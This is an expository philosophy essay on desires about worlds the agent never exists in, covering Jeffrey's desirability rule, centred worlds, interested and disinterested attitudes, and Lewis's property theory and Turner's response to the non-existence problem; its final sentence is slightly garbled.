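# Preferences about worlds an agent is not part of: interested, disinterested and impartial attitudes

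## Worlds, propositions and preferences

Decision theory describes an agent by what it believes and by how it ranks the ways things might go. The agent usually exists in the outcomes it ranks, because it is choosing what to do and each outcome it considers is one in which it has done something. But people also seem to have preferences about histories in which they never exist. For example, a woman who is glad that the Axis lost the Second World War may say that she would also want the Axis to have lost in a history where her grandparents never met and she never existed. Daniel Nolan thinks that many people have preferences of this sort (*Selfless Desires*, 2005). On other philosophers' theories of desire, such preferences are impossible, and her remark is a clumsy report of a preference about the history she lives in. It is also unclear what such a preference could do, since she will never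 act in a history in which she doesn't exist.

In these debates, a world is a complete way things might be, covering all of space and time. A proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true. The proposition that the Axis loses, for example, is the set of all worlds in which the Axis loses, including many that are otherwise nothing like ours. David Lewis (1979) uses the word this way in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* and admits that it is coarse. "2 + 2 = 4" and "123 + 456 = 579" are both true in every world, so they count as one proposition, although a child can believe the first and doubt the second. Lewis suspected that this problem was independent of questions about the self, and he set it aside. He also believed that other worlds exist as concretely as ours does, a view called modal realism, but most of what he and others do with worlds works just as well if they are abstract descriptions.

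An agent's credence in a proposition is her degree of confidence in it, a number from 0 to 1. Her value function assigns a number to each world, higher for the worlds she prefers. The numbers reflect whatever she cares about, and her own welfare may be a small part of that. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a soldier who knowingly chooses a painful death to save his comrades. He too ranks worlds by what he cares about, which includes his comrades' survival. The definition of value should allow for such a choice even if some psychological hedonists are right that nobody ever really makes one, because that would be a finding about human beings.

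### Jeffrey's desirability rule

Values belong to whole worlds, whereas people want things like a dry weekend, which is true in countless worlds, some splendid and some awful. Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), supplied the link. The desirability of a proposition is the average value of the worlds in it, each weighted by its probability given that the proposition is true. Write v(w) for the value of a world w, and C(w | A) for the agent's credence in w on the supposition that A is true. Then the desirability of A is

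D(A) = the sum, over all worlds w in A, of v(w) × C(w | A).

An exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the rule. Someone wants to win the lottery so that she can travel. Suppose there are only two worlds in which she wins, one where she travels, with a value of 10, and one where she stays at home, with a value of 0. She assigns a probability of 0.9 to travelling if she wins. The desirability of winning is therefore 10 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 9.

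Her chance of winning does not affect how desirable winning is. Suppose she gives the first world a credence of nine in a million and the second a credence of one in a million. Dividing each by their total, ten in a million, gives 0.9 and 0.1 again, so the desirability of winning is still 9. This is the right result, because a thing does not become less desirable by being unlikely. Her other beliefs do affect it. If she came to think that her family would talk her out of travelling nine times in ten, the desirability of winning would drop to 1, while the two worlds would keep their values of 10 and 0. Desirability therefore depends on both belief and desire, but the value function does not depend on belief, and any value function can be combined with any credences.

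If the agent's credence in A is exactly 0, the weights are 0 divided by 0, so the rule gives A no desirability. Nolan discusses this problem in a footnote, because it seems to count against desires about things the agent is certain are false. He thinks Jeffrey's system needs very little change beyond allowing conditional probabilities where the condition has probability 0. One could instead say that the system describes only fully rational agents, and that wanting what one is certain will not happen is irrational. The problem is less serious if one starts from the values of worlds. Only the weights for averaging are missing, so the worlds in A can still have values and the agent can still rank them.

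### Preferring, wishing and choosing

To prefer one proposition to another is only to rank it higher. The agent need not have any control over which one comes true. On a rainy day, a man may prefer sun to rain even though he can choose only whether to take an umbrella.

Jeffrey's rule measures preference in this broad sense. One section of his book is titled "Preference between News Items", and a good way to read D(A) is as a measure of how welcome the news that A is true would be. An act can be good news without being a good choice, since it may be a sign of something desirable without doing anything to bring it about. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, therefore separate the desirability of a state of affairs from the choice-worthiness of an action. They point out that Lewis accepted Jeffrey's theory as an account of desirability but wanted a different theory for choice-worthiness,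 one that tracks what acts cause.

Wishing is a preference directed at something the person takes to be false or out of reach. Ninan, in *Self-Location and Other-Location*, groups it with imagining and dreaming as a "counterfactual" attitude. A man looking at a stranger can imagine never having seen him, and he can wish it too. Similarly, the woman who is glad about the war knows that the history without her is not the actual one, and she has no decision to make about it. She may still rank its versions, and Nolan thinks such a ranking can show in what a person regrets or celebrates. So her lack of choice does not show that she has no preference. If it did, she would also have no preferences about the actual outcome of the war, which she cannot affect either.

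### Attitudes about oneself

Some desires are hard to describe as attitudes toward propositions. Nolan gives the example of two amnesiacs in hospital, here called Dan and Ed, who wake in wards that look exactly alike. Each learns that he is one of the two men, that Dan is in Ward 1, and that Ed is in Ward 2, but neither knows which man he is. They then hear that Ed should recover smoothly, while Dan faces hours of painful surgery. Each man now wants not to be Dan.

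Dan wants not to be Dan. This is not a desire for Dan not to be Dan, which is impossible, or for Ed not to be Dan, which is already true and does not satisfy him. Ed also wants not to be Dan, and there is a good sense in which the two men want the same thing, although Ed has it and Dan does not. No set of worlds can be the object of that shared desire, because Dan and Ed live in one world. That world is either in the set or outside it, so the desire would be satisfied for both or for neither.

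An attitude is de dicto if it is directed at a proposition and makes no reference to oneself as oneself. Wanting the Axis to have lost appears to be de dicto. An attitude de se is about oneself as oneself, such as wanting to be warm or wanting not to be Dan. The difference matters to action. In Ninan's example, two people both believe "I am being attacked by a bear". Both will tend to curl up in a ball or climb a tree, even if one of them is mistaken.

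Lewis extends the point with the example of Lingens, a man who has lost his memory in a library. Lingens has worked out that he is one of two lost amnesiacs, one in the main library at Stanford, where the way out is down, and the other in the stacks of Widener, where the way out is up. A world in which both amnesiacs go downstairs is good for Lingens if he is the man at Stanford and bad for him if he is the man in Widener. Before he can decide which way to walk, he has to tell these two cases apart, even though both belong to the same world.

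The usual remedy is to use centred worlds. A centred world is a world with one individual in it marked as "me" and a time at which that individual exists marked as "now". The time is needed for cases like Lewis's insomniac, who knows that he lies awake all through a certain night but still wonders what time it is. The object of a de se attitude is then a set of centred worlds. The hospital case has two centred worlds built on the same world, one centred on Dan and the other on Ed. The object of the desire not to be Dan is a set that includes the one centred on Ed and excludes the one centred on Dan, so both men can have the desire but only Ed's can be satisfied.

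Lewis traces the idea to W. V. Quine, who used it to describe a cat that wants to be on a roof and out of reach of a dog. A world may contain one such cat safe on its roof and another, just like it, in the dog's jaws, so the frightened cat can hardly want or fear that world as a whole. Lewis went on to claim that every belief and desire is de se, even those that appear to be de dicto (the property theory). One can use centred worlds without accepting this claim, for instance by using them for Dan and Ed and plain worlds for the outcome of the war. A centred world always has somebody at its centre, and the dispute about absent agents depends on this feature.

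### What it takes for a world to contain someone

A world contains an agent if she exists in it at some time, however briefly. Let E be the proposition that the agent exists at some time. The worlds in E are her inhabited worlds, and the worlds in not-E are the worlds without her, though other people may live in them. A world in which she dies tomorrow is inhabited, and so is one in which she lived for a week in infancy. The everyday phrase for her absence from a world, "never born", is a little loose, since one can argue about when a person begins to exist. The clearest cases are worlds in which history diverges from its actual course before her conception.

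Wanting to stop existing and wanting never to have existed are therefore different desires, though a miserable person may confuse them. The first concerns how a world that the person inhabits goes on, and for mortals it eventually comes true. The second, Nolan observes, is unsatisfied in every world where someone has it, because only someone who exists can have a desire. He also tells of a philosopher for whom the two desires nearly merged. The man was a presentist, someone who thinks that only present things exist, and he was glad of it because it meant that one day he would not exist at all, rather than merely not existing at that date. On the definition of E just given, his death does not change the fact that he exists in this world, because a world covers all times.

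One account of what makes somebody in another world *her* is identity. The same woman exists in many worlds, just as she exists on many days, and a world is inhabited if she herself is in it. Some who take this view, called haecceitists, hold that her identity across worlds is a basic fact that does not depend on any likeness. Two worlds could then be the same in every describable respect yet differ in that two people had traded places. There could also be a world where a perfect double of the woman lives her whole life but she herself never exists.

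Lewis gives the other answer, that each person lives in only one world and other worlds contain at most her counterparts, people who resemble her closely enough in the respects that matter. An inhabited world, for Lewis, would be one that contains her or a counterpart of hers. Which respects matter, and how much, varies with the context, and Lewis thinks there is no fixed answer to whether a perfect match of origins should be decisive. In some world, for example, her parents had a daughter a year later, from a different egg and sperm, gave her the same name and sent her to the same school. Someone who believes in identity will say that this daughter either is or is not the same woman (most would say not), while someone who believes in counterparts can say that it depends on how one compares them. The border between E and not-E is therefore blurred on Lewis's account. But both accounts allow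 for worlds that are clearly on the not-E side, such as one in which life never began, and those are enough to raise the question about preferences. Nolan words his cases to suit either view, speaking of worlds that contain neither him nor a counterpart of him.

Being at the centre of a centred world is different again, because the centre stands for whoever the agent takes herself, or wants herself, to be, and that may be someone she could never have been. Lewis borrows from John Perry the example of a madman named Heimson who believes that he is David Hume. There is no world in which Heimson is Hume, whether by identity or by any sensible standard of likeness, yet the centred worlds that fit Heimson's belief have Hume at the centre.

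### How much one world includes

A region of reality that is completely cut off from us might be part of our world or a separate world. A preference about that region is a preference about a world the agent is in only if the region is part of our world.

For Lewis, two things belong to the same world if and only if they are related in space or time. They need not be able to affect each other, so he allows for a big world with many causally isolated parts, stacked along an extra dimension like sheets of paper. A person in one part would share a world with everyone in the others. Lewis rules out a world made up of what philosophers call island universes, parts that have no relation to one another in space or time. Because he also held that a thing is possible only if it is true in some world, he had to say that island universes are impossible. He admitted to being tempted by the opposite view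 but thought the matter "negotiable".

Phillip Bricker, in *Island Universes and the Analysis of Modality*, thinks it is not. He first departs from Lewis by letting relations other than spatial and temporal ones hold a world together, so that two disconnected spacetimes could still be parts of one world if something else linked them. He then also allows islands with no link of any kind. His argument starts from what he calls the principle of solitude, which says that for anything that is part of a world, an exact duplicate of it could exist all by itself. In a world where only neighbouring regions are directly linked, distant regions are connected only through what lies between them. If we treat two distant regions as a single thing, the principle implies that a duplicate of that pair could exist alone. Without the regions in between, nothing would connect the duplicate's two halves, so they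 would be islands.

Lewis could reject the principle. He accepted that any one thing can exist without any other given thing, which is weaker than saying that a thing can exist without anything else. Bricker replies that the weaker claim is too weak. It lets a red ball exist without this or that green cube, but it does not guarantee that the ball could exist with nothing green around, and surely it could. Once one has granted that, he thinks, there is no good reason not to grant that the ball could exist entirely alone. The reply has some force, though a person who starts out sure that all of reality must be connected will probably accept some intermediate principle instead.

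Suppose Bricker is right and there are island universes. He would rather call each connected piece a "world" and say that several worlds are actual together, but he grants that one could equally well call the whole collection a single world, and that the difference is only one of terminology. If a world is a complete way things might be, it is more natural to call the whole collection one world, since a description that left out an existing island would be incomplete. A woman who hopes that nobody is suffering in some island universe then has a hope about the world she lives in, however little she can do about it. The history in which her grandparents never met, by contrast, is another way the whole of reality could have been, rather than a further region of it.

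## Interested and disinterested attitudes

An attitude is interested if its proposition is true only in worlds where the agent exists, and disinterested if its proposition is true only in worlds where she never exists. If E is the set of worlds where she exists, the proposition is a subset of E in the first case and of not-E in the second. A woman who wants to hear one day that her country is at peace has an interested attitude, because she can hear this only in a world where she exists. If she wants the Axis to have lost in a history where her grandparents never met, her attitude is disinterested.

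Whether an attitude is interested depends on whose it is. Nolan compares two worlds that do not contain him. In one, kidnappers seize his parents, separate them and torture them to death six months before the date of his actual conception. In the other, his parents stay together and are happy, although they discover they can never have children. He much prefers the second world, and his preference is disinterested because he exists in neither. His parents exist in both, so the same preference would be interested if they had it.

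A preference compares two propositions, and it is interested or disinterested only if both entail E or both entail not-E. A preference for a world without oneself over a world with oneself is therefore neither, and it raises separate difficulties. Only the impossible proposition, which is true in no world, meets both definitions.

### Everyday meanings and self-interest

The everyday meanings of "interested" and "disinterested" differ from the ones used here. In ordinary English, a disinterested person has nothing to gain or lose, like a judge with no shares in the company before her. *Capabilities* (2024), a paper on what it is for an organism to be capable of something, says roughly that you have an interest in a thing if whatever affects it can also affect you. People have an interest in keeping their neighbourhood clean, but not the surfaces of passing asteroids. (Someone who lacks interest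 in the sense of curiosity is uninterested.) Suppose an astronomer wants the asteroid she discovered to stay clean. She is disinterested in the everyday sense, but her attitude is interested on the definition above, because she could not have discovered an asteroid without existing.

"Interested" and "disinterested" are not standard terms for this distinction. The nearest established term is Nolan's "selfless desires", meaning desires that rank outcomes in which the person who has them does not exist. When he writes that somebody might value the end of the Nazi death camps "on disinterested grounds", he is using the word in its ordinary sense.

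"Selfless" can mislead too, because it also means generous. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, describes two friends who both crave the last slice of pizza. One falsely says he couldn't eat another thing and lets the other have it. This is selfless in the everyday sense, but he wants to give up the slice for his friend, and he cannot do that in a world where he doesn't exist. Heathwood also discusses a person who diverts a runaway trolley from five workers onto herself. He remarks that she does not exist in the outcome she prefers, meaning that she is dead from then on and will have no more desires to satisfy. But that world contains her whole life up to the moment she pulled the lever, so it belongs to E and her preference is interested.

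Disinterested attitudes can be unkind. Nolan imagines someone who hates all sentient life and who, even among worlds that don't include her, would prefer one with a few hundred barely sentient animals to one with billions of humans. Disinterested attitudes can also be partial, like Nolan's preference about his own parents, whereas impartial preferences stay the same when people swap places.

The closest earlier definition comes from a debate about self-interest. Some philosophers had identified what is in a person's interest with what she most wants to do, all things considered. Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, objected that this leaves no room for self-sacrifice. If a woman knowingly gives up her life for others, that is what she most wanted to do, so the theory implies that she acted in her own interest. In a footnote, he proposed that a desire bears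 on a person's self-interest only if the thing she wants could not obtain at a time unless she existed at that time. This excludes her desires for justice or for other people's welfare, because those things "can obtain whether or not the agent exists at all".

This test is stricter about time than the definition of an interested attitude, because Overvold requires the agent to exist when the outcome obtains, whereas E requires only that she exist at some time. *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice* (1991) rejects his requirement as counterintuitive, along with the idea that well-being consists in satisfying desires. Overvold's test also sorts desires into two groups, whereas the definitions above allow for three. The desires he excludes include any that concern only worlds without the agent, but most of them are for things that could happen whether or not she exists.

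Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, uses an example from David Velleman to point out that the test does not pick out what is good for the agent either. A person may want to do her duty even when it leaves her much worse off. She cannot do her duty unless she exists, so her desire passes the test and counts as interested, but it is not self-interested, because satisfying it can be a sacrifice.

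Barrett thinks that the person for whose sake one has a desire is a basic feature of it, along with its object and strength. A father may want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own. Barrett argues that this difference remains even when the desire is not a means to anything, so it cannot be explained by saying that a father who wants the award for his own sake wants it only as a means to parental pride. If a friend's child is in danger, for example, one can want the child to be safe, as an end in itself, either for the child's sake or for the friend's. If Barrett is right, a selfish desire and an unselfish one can have the same set of worlds as their object, and no way of sorting propositions by who exists in them can distinguish the two desires.

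### Mixed propositions

Most of what people want is mixed, meaning that it holds in some worlds in E and some in not-E. Peace, for example, is possible with or without any given person, and so is a victory for a devoted fan's team. Any mixed proposition p splits into "p and E" and "p and not-E". An attitude toward the first is interested, and an attitude toward the second is disinterested.

The desirability of p is a weighted average of the desirabilities of these parts. By Jeffrey's rule, D(p) is the sum of v(w) × C(w | p) over all the worlds w in p. Take first the worlds in p where the agent exists. For each of them,

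C(w | p) = C(E | p) × C(w | p and E).

In words, the probability of w given p is the probability that the agent exists given p, multiplied by the probability of w given that p is true and she exists. The factor C(E | p) is the same for all these worlds, so one can take it outside the sum. What remains is the sum of v(w) × C(w | p and E), which is D(p and E). The worlds without the agent work in the same way, with not-E in place of E. Adding the two halves gives

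D(p) = C(E | p) × D(p and E) + C(not-E | p) × D(p and not-E).

The derivation treats the agent's existence as one more proposition, which suits Jeffrey's theory in the form that he and the mathematician Ethan Bolker gave it. As *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) explains, acts, states and consequences are all propositions in that framework, and the same propositions have both probabilities and desirabilities. L. J. Savage's 1954 theory keeps states, acts and outcomes apart, so one would first have to decide whether the agent's existence is part of the state or part of the outcome. The Jeffrey–Bolker framework also has no smallest propositions. One can always divide a description further, so single worlds never appear. The formula still holds, since it contains only p, E and their combinations.

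It does require nonzero credence in each part. An agent who is certain that she exists gives the second part no weight, which matters a great deal for choice.

### Four worlds

In *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Turner (2009) supposes that he wishes for world peace and compares two worlds that do not contain him, one peaceful and one at war. He thinks that, as far as this wish is concerned, he ought to favour the peaceful one. The table adds a peaceful world and a warring world that do contain the agent, and gives the values that three people might assign to all four.

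| | Agent, peace | Agent, war | No agent, peace | No agent, war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Someone who cares only about the worlds she lives in | 10 | 0 | no ranking | no ranking |
| Sadsack | 2 | 0 | 10 | 6 |

The humanitarian cares about peace and gives no weight to whether she is there to enjoy it. The woman in the second row has no preference at all between the last two worlds, which is different from being indifferent between them. If she gave both a 5, she would be indifferent, and she would also have ranked them between the two worlds she lives in.

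Gaps like hers need not be irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in asking only that preferences be "coherently extendible", meaning that the gaps can be filled without breaking the other rules of rational preference, such as transitivity (if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A). She meets this requirement because any two numbers would fill her gaps coherently. Filling in 10 and 0 would give her the humanitarian's preferences, while 0 and 10 would make her prefer peace in worlds she is part of and war in worlds she isn't.

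Nolan's character Sadsack wants most of all not to exist. Nolan describes Sadsack's ranking only in words, and the numbers in the table are one way to fit that description. Both worlds without Sadsack must rank above both worlds with him. He can still have preferences among the worlds without him, for instance that the Axis lose. Nolan suggests that he may also need some preferences about the worlds he does live in for other people to make sense of him. He might want to stop existing soon, want people to leave him alone, or prefer falling unconscious to going dancing. In the table, he prefers peace to war whether he exists or not. Nolan allows that such a ranking may be irrational but thinks it is perfectly intelligible, since one could use it to predict what Sadsack would do.

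The three people agree about the two worlds that contain the agent. The zero and the unit of a value scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so Sadsack's values of 2 and 0, taken alone, express the same ranking as the others' 10 and 0. The three differ only about the worlds without them. Nolan observes that two people could similarly agree about which worlds they want to live in but disagree about whether an Axis victory would be worse in a world without them.

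Sadsack knows that he exists, so applying the formula to his values requires somebody who does not know this. Suppose an outside observer has learned what Sadsack values but has no idea whether he was ever born. Her credences in the four worlds, in the order of the table, are 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. With these she can work out how welcome a piece of news would be by Sadsack's standards. Her credence in peace is 0.6, half of it for the world with Sadsack and half for the world without him, so

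D(peace) = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.

Her credence in war, 0.4, also divides equally, so

D(war) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 3.

By the same method, the news that Sadsack exists has a desirability of 1.2, and the news that he does not exist has a desirability of 8.4. With the humanitarian's values, both figures are 6, so the news that she exists is as good as the news that she does not. For the woman who leaves the last two worlds unranked, the observer cannot calculate the desirability of peace, because half of the average is missing.

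These results depend on the observer's opinion that peace is equally likely with and without the agent. Suppose she comes to think that war is a sign of Sadsack's absence, perhaps because his parents would probably not have met in wartime. Her new credences are 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The desirability of peace is now 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6, and the desirability of war is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. War is now better news than peace by Sadsack's standards because it is evidence that he was never born, even though he prefers peace to war both in worlds with him and in worlds without him. An attitude toward a mixed proposition can therefore be a poor guide to the attitudes toward its two parts.

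### Grandchildren, never being born, and peace

An old woman wants her grandchildren to thrive after her death. She could not have grandchildren without existing at some time, so every world in which her desire is satisfied contains her, which makes the desire interested. On Overvold's test, however, it would not bear on her self-interest, because she will no longer exist when her grandchildren thrive.

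She might add that she does not care about them *as* her grandchildren and simply wants those two children to do well. How we classify her desire then depends on whether the same two children could have had a different grandmother. Many philosophers think that nobody could have had different parents, and on that view the desire is still interested. If the children could have come from another family, the desire is mixed.

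Wanting never to have been born is disinterested, because the object of the desire is not-E, that the agent does not exist. Nolan remarks that people who say they want this presumably do not mean that they wish they had come into existence without being born. Someone who wishes she had been born in another town still wants to exist, so her wish is interested.

The definition departs furthest from the everyday word when a man wishes he had never been born purely because it would have spared him his own suffering. His attitude counts as disinterested, even though he is not at all a disinterested party in the everyday sense. He also doesn't need any view about what would have happened without him. Sadsack could give both of the worlds without him a value of 8 and still prefer never having existed.

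A wish that there had never been any sentient life is harder to classify. It is disinterested if the person who has it could only have existed as a sentient being. But Nolan mentions that someone might want to exist as a non-sentient thing. If that is possible, she exists in some worlds without sentient life, and the wish is mixed.

Finally, a woman may say that she wants peace "whether or not I exist". If this describes a single proposition, the last five words add nothing to it. The proposition is true in all the peaceful worlds, with or without her, so it is mixed. More likely she means that she has two preferences, an interested one for peace over war in the worlds where she exists and a disinterested one for peace over war in the worlds where she does not.

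Someone can prefer peace to war overall without preferring it both in the worlds that include her and in the worlds that don't. Suppose she begrudges other people a peace that she cannot share. She values peace at 10 if she is part of the world and 0 if she is not, and war at 0 and 4 respectively. With the observer's original credences, peace has a desirability of 5 and war a desirability of 2, so she prefers peace overall, even though she prefers war in the worlds without her. Conversely, Sadsack has both of the separate preferences but ranks war higher overall once war becomes a sign of his absence.

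Wanting peace whether or not one exists is also different from wanting there to be peace *if* one exists. Nolan uses such a conditional to paraphrase the desire to live in a world where the Axis loses, which he would ascribe to an American or a Russian who just wants to have been on the winning side. On the usual reading in logic, a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. So "If I exist, there is peace" is true in every world without the speaker, including the one at war. With the observer's original credences and the humanitarian's values, peace has a desirability of 10 and the conditional only 7.5, because the conditional allows for war in a world without her.

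## Whether a desire can be about a world without the person who has it

The humanitarian prefers peace to war even among worlds where she never exists, and Sadsack most wants to be absent altogether. Neither can have such a preference according to the property theory, an influential theory of what desires are about that Turner credits to David Lewis and Roderick Chisholm. The theory's main attraction is its neat account of attitudes about oneself. The trouble appears only when one extends that account to every other attitude.

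### The property theory

On the property theory, the object of a belief or desire is always a property. To believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself, and to desire something is to want to have a property. The theory suits de se attitudes well. Dan and Ed, the two amnesiacs, both want to have the property of not being Dan, which Ed has and Dan lacks.

Lewis's account is harder to apply to attitudes that seem to have nothing to do with oneself. He defines a property as the set of all possible beings that have it, so living in a world where people will someday inhabit five planets counts as a property. Every proposition therefore has a corresponding property, that of living in a world where the proposition is true. A man who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone believes that he lives in a world where it does. If he only wishes that it did, he wishes he lived in such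 a world. In the same way, "I want peace" becomes "I want to live in a peaceful world".

Lewis argues that this translation loses no information. Suppose two different propositions, X and Y, corresponded to the same property. Since they are different, there is a world where one is true and the other false. Anyone living there would have the property because the first is true and lack it because the second is false, which is a contradiction. So each proposition has a property of its own. The argument works only if every world has at least one inhabitant, which Lewis ensures by treating a world as a part of itself, and so as one of its own inhabitants. Some properties, however, correspond to no proposition. Being warm is an example, because some people in our world are warm and others are not.

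Dan and Ed have already shown that desires need these extra properties. Lewis makes the same point with two gods who share a world, know exactly which world it is, and want to inhabit no other. If one of them also came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would want something more than before, but there would be no further proposition for him to want.

Lewis also considers wanting to be a poached egg. No poached egg is a counterpart of his, so the proposition that he is one is true in no world. He asks how he could want this proposition to be true while recognising that it is impossible. The property of being a poached egg is a much better object for the desire, since poached eggs have it.

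### The crusader and the snob

If every desire is a desire to have a property, then people who want the world to be better want to have the property of living in a better world. Lewis points this out himself. He says that a saintly crusader who would like to live in a world without avoidable misery wants a nice location in logical space, the space of all possible worlds, just as a snob who would like to live in a better part of town wants a nice location in ordinary space. He hoped this comparison would improve our opinion of the snob rather than lower our opinion of the crusader.

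Nolan replies that it misdescribes the crusader. Wanting there to be no avoidable suffering is different from wanting not to be in a world that contains it, an attitude he calls "cosmic squeamishness". Suppose two people, one with each desire, imagine a history full of massacres in which neither of them ever existed. The one who wants there to be no avoidable suffering may well feel regret or distaste, but the squeamish one need not, because she is not in that world. They would probably also explain their desires differently. Someone who thinks that every person matters in their own right is likely to have the first desire. The second is more likely in someone preoccupied with moral purity, who hates nearby suffering more than distant suffering and recoils from it as others do from contamination.

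This evidence is suggestive, but a defender of Lewis can answer some of it. The purity-obsessed person also has unusual preferences about worlds she lives in, such as preferring suffering to be far away, and the property theory can represent those. An emotional response to an imagined massacre might show only that vivid scenes are upsetting. A clean test requires two people who have the same preferences about every world they inhabit but differ about the rest, such as the humanitarian and the woman who ranks only the worlds she lives in. If both women are possible, the property theory needs a way to distinguish them.

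### The non-existence problem

Turner gives this difficulty its name and credits it to Peter Markie (1984) as well as to Nolan. He says an attitude "fits" a world if the world is the way the attitude represents it. A desire fits the worlds that would satisfy it, and a belief fits the worlds in which it would be true.

The first form of the problem concerns Sadsack's desire not to exist:

1. On the property theory, Sadsack wants the property of non-existence.
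2. A desire fits a world if and only if the person who has it has the desired property in that world.
3. Anything that has a property in a world exists in that world.
4. So there is no world in which Sadsack has the property of non-existence, since he would have to exist there to have it.
5. So Sadsack's desire fits no world.

The conclusion is wrong, because there are plenty of worlds without Sadsack and every one of them is just what he wants.

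The second form concerns a pacifist's desire for peace, and it uses the same two assumptions about fit and existence:

1. On the property theory, the pacifist wants the property of being such that there is peace.
2. A desire fits a world if and only if the person who has it has the desired property in that world.
3. Anything that has a property in a world exists in that world.
4. So the pacifist does not have this property in any world where he never exists, however peaceful that world is.
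5. So his desire fits neither a peaceful world without him nor a warring one, and it gives him no preference between them.

Sadsack's case is particularly awkward for Lewis, who faulted the rival theory for giving the desire to be a poached egg an empty object. His own theory also gives the desire not to exist an empty object. If a property is the set of possible beings that have it, then non-existence is the empty set, because no possible being has it. There is only one empty set, so wanting not to exist and wanting to be a round square would be wanting the same thing.

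Nolan considers two ways to find a better object for Sadsack's desire. One is to add impossible individuals, who both exist and don't exist in their worlds. But then Sadsack would desire something impossible, whereas a world without Sadsack is possible. The other is to use the set of all individuals who live in worlds without Sadsack. But wanting to be one of them is wanting to be someone or something that Sadsack could not be. On this proposal, anyone who wanted to be a poached egg would want not to exist.

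The second idea works better for peace. Everyone in a peaceful world has the property of living in a peaceful world, so we could let the pacifist's desire fit a world whenever *everything* in that world has this property, whether or not he is there. But this rule fails for desires about oneself, since a man who wants to be warm does not need everything in the world to be warm. The property theory would then need one rule for peace and another for warmth, although its uniform treatment of attitudes was a large part of its appeal. The rule also doesn't help with Sadsack's case, because nothing in any world has the property of non-existence.

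### Why belief causes less trouble

Nolan thinks that the property theory is much more plausible for beliefs than for desires. Anyone who correctly believes that snow is white must exist, so she also lives in a world where snow is white. Lewis sometimes suggested that a person's beliefs are more like a map than a list of sentences. A map has no separate part for the belief that some architects have noses. A person's map of the world normally includes herself, so if it shows that some architects have noses, it also shows that she lives in a world where they do. There may be no real difference between the two beliefs.

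Someone who is certain that she exists is exactly as confident that there is peace as she is that there is peace and she exists. But she can value a peaceful world without her at 10 and a warring world without her at 0, since those values do not depend on her credences. Nolan allows that rationality may require her to be certain that she exists, but he sees no similar requirement that she be indifferent among worlds in which she doesn't.

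The problem also arises for belief. Turner imagines that the philosopher Peter Unger's early arguments have convinced him that he himself does not exist. His belief is false, but it should be true in worlds without him. The property theory, combined with the two assumptions above, implies that there are no worlds where it is true. Nolan adds that people who are very ill, or misled by philosophy, might be more confident that something is true than that it is true and they exist. The problem is therefore about how attitudes in general fit worlds. It is more pressing for desire because hardly anyone doubts their own existence, whereas many people care about what happens whether or not they are there.

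### Having a property at a world

The obvious way to solve the problem is to reexamine the two shared assumptions. Turner calls the one about fit the Natural Account of Fit and the one about existence Property Actualism. Some philosophers would reject Property Actualism. Others keep it but deny that anyone could fail to exist. Timothy Williamson, for example, holds that everything exists necessarily, and that what we call a world without Sadsack is a world in which Sadsack exists but is not concrete. Sadsack would then want to be non-concrete, a property he can have. Turner would rather not rest an account of desire on a disputed view of existence, so he changes the account of fit.

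He begins with a similar problem for people who think attitudes are about propositions. Suppose Newton wants Leibniz not to exist. Some philosophers believe Leibniz himself is a constituent of the proposition that Leibniz does not exist. If a proposition cannot exist without its constituents, and cannot be true in a world where it doesn't exist, then this proposition isn't true in any world. Newton's desire could therefore never be satisfied, even though the missing person is Leibniz, not Newton.

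The solution comes from Kit Fine, who distinguished an inner from an outer notion of truth. On the inner notion, a proposition has to exist in a world to be true there. On the outer notion, we judge the proposition from our own world by comparing it with what goes on in the other one. Similarly, a sentence written today can correctly describe the age of the dinosaurs as an age without sentences. Turner calls a proposition true *in* a world if it is true there on the inner notion, and true *at* a world if it is true there on the outer one. The proposition that Leibniz does not exist is true at every world without Leibniz, which is enough for Newton's desire to fit those worlds.

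Turner then extends the distinction to properties. Sadsack cannot have the property of non-existence in a world, but he can have it at a world. To explain what this means, he combines the person with the property to get a proposition. Combining Sadsack with non-existence gives the proposition that Sadsack does not exist. In general, for each property F there is a function p that takes any individual x to the proposition that x has F. Turner's rule is that

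x has F at a world w if and only if p(x) is true at w.

On his revised account of fit, a desire fits a world if and only if the person with the desire has the desired property *at* that world. Sadsack's desire now fits every world without Sadsack. For the property of being such that there is peace, the function yields the same proposition for everyone, that there is peace. The pacifist's desire therefore fits every peaceful world, including those without him.

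Turner considers an objection about the step from a property to a proposition. "Fido is non-brown" describes Fido as being a certain way, whereas "It is not the case that Fido is brown" only negates the claim that he is brown. Likewise, "Sadsack is non-existent" might describe Sadsack as being a certain way, in which case it cannot be true even *at* a world without Sadsack. "It is not the case that Sadsack exists" is true at such a world, but the objector denies that combining Sadsack with a property produces this proposition. Similarly, "I am such that there is peace" might describe me as being a certain way, in which case it cannot be true at a world without me. "There is peace" can be true at such a world, but the objector denies that combining me with a property produces it.

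Turner is not sure the distinction is real, but he shows that he doesn't need to settle the question. If properties don't yield the right propositions, he takes the functions themselves as the objects of attitudes. The object of Sadsack's desire is then the function that takes any x to the proposition that it is not the case that x exists. These functions handle de se attitudes as well as properties did. If Hume and a deluded admirer both believe "I am Hume", their beliefs have the same object, the function that takes any x to the proposition that x is Hume. It yields a true proposition for Hume and a false one for the admirer. An objector may complain that this is no longer the property theory. Turner is content to call it a retreat to "higher, firmer ground", since he wanted to show only that attitudes with first-person content can fit worlds where the person doesn't exist.

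I the logic of this, the reply works, and it also changes the theory more than the name suggests.

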